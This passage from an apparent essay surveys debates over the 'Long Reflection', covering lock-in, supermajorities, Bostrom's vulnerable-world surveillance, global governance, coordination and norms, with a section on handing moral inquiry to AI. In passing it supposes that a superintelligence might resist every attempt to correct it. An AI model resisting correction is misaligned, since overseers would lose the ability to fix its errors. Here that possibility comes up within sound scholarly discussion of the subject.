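Ord suggests that humanity might adopt minimising lock-in, or preserving its options, as a guiding principle. Taken literally, even this principle gives humanity a reason to close off one option, deliberate extinction, because choosing it would eliminate all the others. In an endnote that MichaelA quotes, Ord writes that one might conclude that humanity should lock in nothing except the minimisation of lock-in.

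He finds this principle elegant but thinks humanity could improve on it by making such choices slow and difficult instead of impossible. People could delay their own ability to choose extinction, or require a large supermajority. They would then be less likely to destroy themselves by accident, but could still choose extinction if they somehow came to realise it was for the best.

Existential security creates a similar tension, because protecting humanity's potential means locking in a commitment to avoid catastrophe. Ord argues that a few constraints can prevent the far greater lock-in that a catastrophe would cause. He still hesitates to make the commitment absolute, for example through a strict budget for total risk across all future centuries. He suggests a softer commitment that, like a constitution, later generations could change only with great difficulty.

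These remedies have drawbacks. If a major step required the support of 80% of humanity, just over 20% could block it forever, even if the majority was right. A lower threshold would make it easier to approve a disastrous step. Ord does not say how high the threshold should be, and people would have to set it before they could learn from the reflection which mistake was worse.

The EA Forum's *Long reflection* raises the broader objection that reducing existential risk conflicts with preserving options so often that it may make no sense to treat them as successive stages. For instance, a society might have to decide how much freedom to give up for safety before it has had time to reflect on what freedom is worth. Ord partly accepts this. He says in the book that if some ethical questions prove even more urgent than existential security, people should explore them while making themselves safe.

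### Whether people would reach better answers

More time does not guarantee better thinking. In Wiblin and colleagues' interview with Ord, Arden Koehler asked whether the reflection might turn into ordinary, tribal politics. Ord agreed that political debate is very poor. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects who holds power today. If some disagreements can't be resolved, he would settle for the best achievable compromise. He takes some comfort that few people are fighting over the long-term future yet, though he thinks this could change once they can act on their conclusions.

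It's also possible that humanity will never get the chance to reflect. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, points out that if careful and open-minded people control the future, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return before such people take charge. Gloor thinks this weakens the argument that we can concentrate on survival and leave the moral questions to our descendants.

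Another criticism, aimed at the version in MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, is that halting physical progress would make people worse at reasoning. Businesses that misunderstand the world lose money, and armies that do so lose battles. Without such tests, ideas might spread because they were enjoyable to believe or because believers punished dissent. If the economy also stopped growing, people could gain only at one another's expense, and they would use moral arguments to compete. The critic notes that Japan closed itself off from most of the world for more than two centuries without making any great advance as a result.

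The critic admits that MacAskill does not clearly prohibit economic growth, but thinks later generations might easily interpret the plan that way. Ord's version is less open to this objection, because business and science would continue. The evidence that competition improves morality is also weak. Greek cities fought and traded constantly in Aristotle's time, yet he did not conclude that slavery was wrong. Slavery was profitable and armies could supply the slaves, so competition may have helped to preserve it.

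A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* raises a related worry that also applies to Ord. Each step in a long argument may contain an error, so people need to keep testing their conclusions in practice. The reader concludes that humanity should reflect while it expands into space. Ord's rule allows plenty of experiments on Earth, where people can abandon the failures. Experiments with distant colonies would provide more evidence, but the failures might be permanent.

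### Leaving the thinking to AI

Some early readers of *The Precipice* wondered how a long reflection could fit with a superintelligence that shares human values. Such a system could speed up moral inquiry so much that the reflection would not take long. And if its designers had to decide which values to give it, humanity would need to do most of its reflecting before building it.

MacAskill had already said in his interview with the Future of Life Institute that it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, because this would close off too many options. He suggested that the systems instead supply arguments, and perhaps new experiences that people would find morally informative, while people judged what was right. People might later hand over some of those judgments, but only gradually. Designers would therefore need to make AI that people could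 control, but they would not have to settle the ultimate questions of ethics first.

*For A Deep Reflection* is more willing to rely on AI. It suggests that reflection with AI's help could achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand, which would make a "Deep Reflection" practical. But under MacAskill's division of labour, people still have to understand the arguments and decide whether they agree. Even if AI could produce a thousand years' worth of moral philosophy in a month, people would need much longer to absorb it. Whoever chose which arguments they saw would also greatly influence their conclusions.

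Ord avoids the problem by putting the reflection before superintelligence. In 2026 he wrote that he had always envisaged this order and thought MacAskill had too. He argued that humanity need not accept the risk of building superintelligence to get help with its thinking, since it could develop narrower tools along the lines of Wikipedia and theorem provers. His account of MacAskill's view is doubtful, though. In 2018 MacAskill described a reflection that would begin with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now" and discussed AI systems that would already be running the economy.

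### Later versions by MacAskill and Dai

MacAskill now plans explicitly for a world after superintelligence. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he described "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a truly good future. He contrasts it with aiming directly at a utopia, which is likely to build in today's errors, and with fixing obvious problems one at a time, which could miss threats to humanity's survival.

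MacAskill compares this to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, because its members locked in a process for deliberating and experimenting rather than a particular outcome. He also wants many people to share power. He argues that any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views and is less likely to correct them without equals who can push back.

The American example is less reassuring than MacAskill makes it sound. The delegates of 1787 allowed slavery to continue and barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Americans did use the amendment process to abolish slavery, but only in 1865, after a civil war.

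Dai (2026) doubts that people can reflect well even with enough time. He proposes the name "Long Self-Correction" because he thinks humans are too flawed to build very powerful technologies safely. In his view, they have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not realise how bad they are. They also compete for status, and plausible arguments easily mislead them. His main hope is that people have somehow made progress on these problems over a very long time, and might continue to do so if nobody gains the power to derail the process permanently.

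Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He admitted that he had not explicitly thought about many of the flaws Dai described when he wrote the book, and was not sure how to make the claim that humans are bad at philosophy precise. But he too relies on the messy progress of the last three thousand years, through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society.

Dai and Ord still disagree about what should come first. Dai thinks humanity can secure its future only after the self-correction is largely complete, because a flawed society might drift towards the wrong values or end the process early out of overconfidence. Ord would deal with the immediate dangers first. He expects traps during the reflection to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, though he concedes that it is a simplification to say every trap would be removed beforehand.

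Ord also worries less about a bad start because he does not want the reflection to have a formal structure, which he thinks could make it more likely to get stuck. It is easier to avoid formal structure in the discussion than in the decisions that follow from it. A supermajority needs rules about who votes and who counts the votes, and the people who write those rules will have the flaws Dai describes.

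## Whether security and reflection would need centralized control

Somebody would have to enforce the rules, whoever wrote them. Critics raise two objections about this, and answering one would not answer the other. The first is that humanity could become safe only through intrusive policing and a very powerful international authority. The second is that the Long Reflection would itself need such control, even after the dangers had passed.

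### A technology that anyone could use

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

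That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no dependable way to make countries cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And human motives vary so much that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. Governments could not confiscate all the glass, and physicists would keep rediscovering the secret. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today, and the threat of punishment would not deter those who didn't mind dying.

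To survive this, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to stop an attack while it was being prepared. Bostrom pictures everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings, and if it detects something suspicious, officers can send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost around $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. But it would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might spread in days, so states might need the system before they knew of any technology that required it.

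Surveillance does little about a different vulnerability, in which a country can destroy its rivals without suffering retaliation. The danger then comes from governments, and Bostrom thinks the remedy is global governance strong enough to restrain them. A world government, a dominant superpower, or very robust cooperation between states could provide this.

Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also acknowledges that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live, which is close to Caplan's worry. He does not say whether, overall, the protection is worth the danger.

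Only part of this argument applies to Ord. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts global GDP by more than half for over a decade. Ord's existential security is compatible with disasters on that scale if humanity can recover from them. A weapon that let anyone destroy a city would make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense without necessarily threatening humanity's whole future. But a plague that one person could release and that would kill nearly everyone is an existential risk in Ord's sense too, so the argument still applies to him in that case.

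Bostrom and Ord recommend similar first steps. Bostrom suggests strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers and monitoring scientists in certain laboratories. He warns that such measures cover only some possible black balls and might work only for a time. If they failed, he would turn to the kind of surveillance that Ord fears could entrench an oppressive regime.

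### Whether safety would use up the choices

Michael Aird, who collected quotations about the Long Reflection under the name MichaelA, asked Ord in 2020 whether humanity might have to lock in certain things to become secure, before it had any chance to reflect. Adopting Bostrom's policing and global governance might lead to permanent totalitarianism, or to something milder, such as extreme norms of caution that stifle free thought. Limits on central power would not prevent the milder outcome, since a society could keep its courts and elections and still treat every unusual idea as a danger.

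In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker doubted that humanity could eliminate existential risk without first making momentous and irreversible decisions. He argued that it would need radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single dominant power, and that these would have to be authoritarian to stop people from acting in their own rational self-interest. He was mainly criticizing MacAskill's version of the reflection, which would last 10,000 years.

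The argument that existential security would require authoritarianism is weak. Democracies already stop people from acting in their own interest when they collect taxes or prevent a factory from dumping waste in a river. Ord would ask governments to do the same for a short list of extremely dangerous activities.

Stocker's point about irreversible decisions is harder to answer. Any member of the BWC can withdraw with three months' notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause, which North Korea invoked in 2003. If the institutions that protect humanity let countries leave this easily, risk may be low, but nobody can count on it staying low. Institutions that were harder to leave would bind later generations to their founders' decisions. Ord's preferred commitment, which later generations could change only with great difficulty, falls in between. But people would still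 have to write it before the reflection, using the moral views that the reflection is supposed to improve.

### The danger of emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, worry that fear of extinction could trigger a "Stomp Reflex", in which rulers respond to a threat by using emergency powers to reassert their authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still broadly supported the country's surveillance network two decades later. The country had already responded to nuclear weapons by giving the president sole power to launch an attack that could kill tens of millions. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

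They add an objection unrelated to privacy, which is that a system for watching everybody might miss the people who most need watching. The organizations most likely to create catastrophic technologies are powerful states, military industries and huge technology firms, and these often control the surveillance as well.

Here they criticize Bostrom's tags and an earlier paper in which he argued that a country's decision to develop an extinction-threatening technology outside international control could justify violating its sovereignty. They go too far in calling mass surveillance his "preferred solution", since he recommends it only for certain kinds of technology and leaves the overall balance open. They reply that he also presented the idea in a box of policy implications, a magazine article and a popular talk, so readers could reasonably take it as advice.

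Cremer and Kemp say much less against Ord on this subject, and they never claim that he recommends mass surveillance. They cite his phrase "existential security" as an example of scholars invoking security, which can help move an issue from ordinary politics to unelected military and intelligence officials. They also object that he treats halting technology as infeasible and lists completely renouncing technological progress among possible dystopias. They think this leaves humanity with a false choice between dangerous inventions and intrusive control, when it could ban some of the inventions. Ord has since moved closer to their position by calling for a moratorium on superintelligence.

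Cremer and Kemp's broadest criticism concerns what they call the techno-utopian approach, in which they include *The Precipice*. This approach combines enthusiasm for transforming human nature, a utilitarian wish to maximize total well-being, and the view that effects on the far future matter most. They credit Peter Singer and the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, with noticing a danger in this outlook. If the survival of a vast future civilization outweighs everything else, almost any action that seems to make it more likely can appear justified. Cremer and Kemp don't accuse the approach's supporters of wanting this, and compare them to Marx, who never meant communism to justify Stalin.

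Ord has a partial defence, because he counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. If a surveillance programme cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of unrecoverable dystopia by two, it would increase existential risk by his accounting. But he might count a brutal emergency regime that fell after fifty years as only a dark age. To rule out such a regime, Ord needs moral limits that don't depend on the size of the future.

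### Hanson's argument about ordinary change

Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that the Long Reflection would require a world government even if humanity could become safe without centralized control. He reasoned that people's small, local choices often resemble one another because people share expectations and desires. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to changes so broad and deep that society could reverse them only at enormous cost. For example, millions of separate purchases and planning decisions rebuilt the world's cities around the car, though nobody voted for that outcome.

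Hanson argues that preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics. He thinks coordination this strong would deserve the name "world government", even without a single political authority. He also argues that people would grow used to a static world of debate about values, and that many would come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and it might continue forever.

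The Long Reflection would need centralized control if it prohibited every change that was hard to reverse, but Ord restricts only bold steps that could lock in much of the future. *For A Deep Reflection* also reports that he did not intend the Long Reflection as an exact proposal.

Ord's narrower rule leaves him with a dilemma, however. If "lock in" covers changes that are very hard, but not impossible, to undo, much of ordinary history qualifies and Hanson's argument applies again. If it covers only steps that are practically impossible to undo, the rule is much easier to enforce, but gradual change could shape the future before the reflection ends. Centuries of fashion, commerce and competition might alter the values that guide people's reflection.

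Ord would probably accept the second result, since he doesn't regard a bad path as an existential catastrophe while humanity can still leave it. This test is easier to apply in some cases than in others. A self-replicating probe launched towards another galaxy could travel too fast for anyone to catch, and a superintelligence might resist every attempt to correct it. Redesigning human minds is harder to classify, because the first thousand people might be able to reverse the procedure, while a population that had depended on it for generations could not.

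Somebody would have to decide such cases and stop anyone who disagreed, and Ord does not say who. Asked a similar question in an online discussion, Aird said he didn't think anyone had a detailed answer. He found some hope in Ord's plan to achieve security before the reflection, because a civilization that had already learned to prevent existential catastrophes would probably have learned how to stop individuals from taking other irreversible steps. This is plausible, but the methods it had learned might be the ones Stocker and Hanson fear.

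Hanson's prediction that people would come to love stasis is speculative, and it fits badly with a long reflection in which science, business and most other parts of life continue. But Ord relies on a similar process when he suggests that a long moratorium on superintelligence would become easier to maintain as people got used to it. People who had grown up with a ban might defend it even after the reasons for it had gone.

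A minority could veto the end of the reflection only if ending it required special permission. Ord describes no single vote to end it, and people could take each step once they were confident enough about it. A minority could still block particular steps, such as settling other galaxies, if these required the kind of supermajority he suggests for choosing extinction. Humanity could set an end date in advance, but groups that wanted to seize territory in space would prepare to race for it as the date approached.

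Hanson's argument also depends heavily on how long the reflection lasts. Over five years, few ordinary choices would accumulate into irreversible change, so there would be little need to control them. But a reflection could be that short only if it relied on very powerful AI, and Ord wants people to reflect before they build it.

### Choosing the future without a world government

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which nobody controls gradual change and competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The rise of agriculture may be a precedent. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win conflicts with hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming, and over thousands of years nearly everyone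 became a farmer.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but have bad long-term effects. Strong multilateral coordination could let many separate actors agree to avoid them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors. He finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of the three. On that assumption,

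P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

If each of these probabilities is 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. It could be higher, because none of the three conditions guarantees a good choice, or even a choice at all.

Ord's hopes rest mainly on coordination, which can work without a central authority. Assadi gives an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the water into numbered places. They drew lots for their starting places, moved along by one each day, and monitored and enforced the system themselves. Countries have similarly coordinated on a global scale to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

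Both agreements could survive some cheating, because an extra boat or a little illegal refrigerant does limited damage. The fishers could also see one another, whereas governments that agree to restrict weapons often can't tell whether the others are complying, and no higher authority can hold them to their promises. Assadi discusses remedies such as requiring countries to deposit large sums they would lose if they broke a treaty. Future software might let governments prove compliance without revealing secrets, but cheats could exploit it. In a 2015 programming contest built around a fictional disarmament treaty, the winner wrote innocent-looking code that let an object with very little fissile material pass as a nuclear weapon. A country could use such code to get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

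If one person could cause a catastrophe, governments would still have to police individuals even if they cooperated perfectly with each other. Each country would have to prevent attacks from its own territory, and Bostrom points out that a single government that refused, perhaps because it valued privacy, would endanger everyone. Strong coordination can therefore replace a world government, but two hundred governments might then run the same surveillance system.

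A defensive advantage could also reduce the need for surveillance. If better air filters, faster vaccines and early detection made it very hard for an engineered disease to spread, states would have less reason to watch everyone who might create one. Bostrom favours developing such technologies, but warns that an adequate defence against some weapons may be much harder to build than the weapons themselves, or may not exist.

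The same defensive advantage could make the Long Reflection harder to protect. Assadi notes that the geometry or physics of outer space may favour defenders. A group that ignored the reflection and settled a distant star system first might be able to hold it against everyone else. Societies on Earth would be safer from one another, but each could become permanently attached to its own values. If a tyrant's borders were impossible to breach, no outsider could help the victims.

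### Norms and rare defectors

Ord argues that people can abandon a technology without being monitored. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that intellectuals between about 1880 and 1920 widely expected societies to use eugenics to improve the human race once they could. Those intellectuals would be bewildered, he said, that scientists can now alter human genes but don't use this ability to create superior people, and that nobody is cloning humans. This restraint holds without inspectors in every laboratory because most researchers think such work is wrong and don't want to do it.

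Ord thinks analysts of AI underrate this kind of change because they assume everyone follows narrow incentives. Men in England shared the vote with women even though this reduced their own power, and he believes a sense of justice was a large part of the reason. He would like AI researchers to feel a similar revulsion towards building systems whose reasoning people can't read. Agreements between companies and protection for whistleblowers could strengthen the norm against building such systems, which would become harder to break the longer it lasted.

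Human cloning is an imperfect example of restraint without enforcement. Assadi mentions that very different countries have similar rules on it, so a scientist who tried it could face legal penalties as well as disgrace. These laws may express a norm against cloning, but they also help to control people who don't share it.

One scientist can break a norm that others keep, as happened with the norm against creating gene-edited babies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Most of the world learned of the experiment only then. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and the norm survived. It could survive because his experiment endangered only a few children. A norm against releasing a sufficiently lethal virus might not survive a single violation, because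 the virus could kill everyone who would enforce it.

Bostrom explains why changing most people's minds helps so little in such cases. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from widely available weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one attacker or many thousands to devastate civilization, so he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one, a gap of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. The chance of that is about 10% if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, and about 5% if it spans six.

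Norms can achieve much more while a technology is difficult to use. Bostrom notes that a dangerous biological technique might at first require specialists in particular laboratories, and that screening those people could gain several years. The same reasoning supports Ord on superintelligence, at least for now. A company needs many skilled employees, vast numbers of chips and a lot of money to train a leading AI system, so a reluctant workforce could slow it down and a single employee could expose it. If cheaper methods later allowed a small team to do this in private, everyone capable of joining such a team would have to accept the norm.
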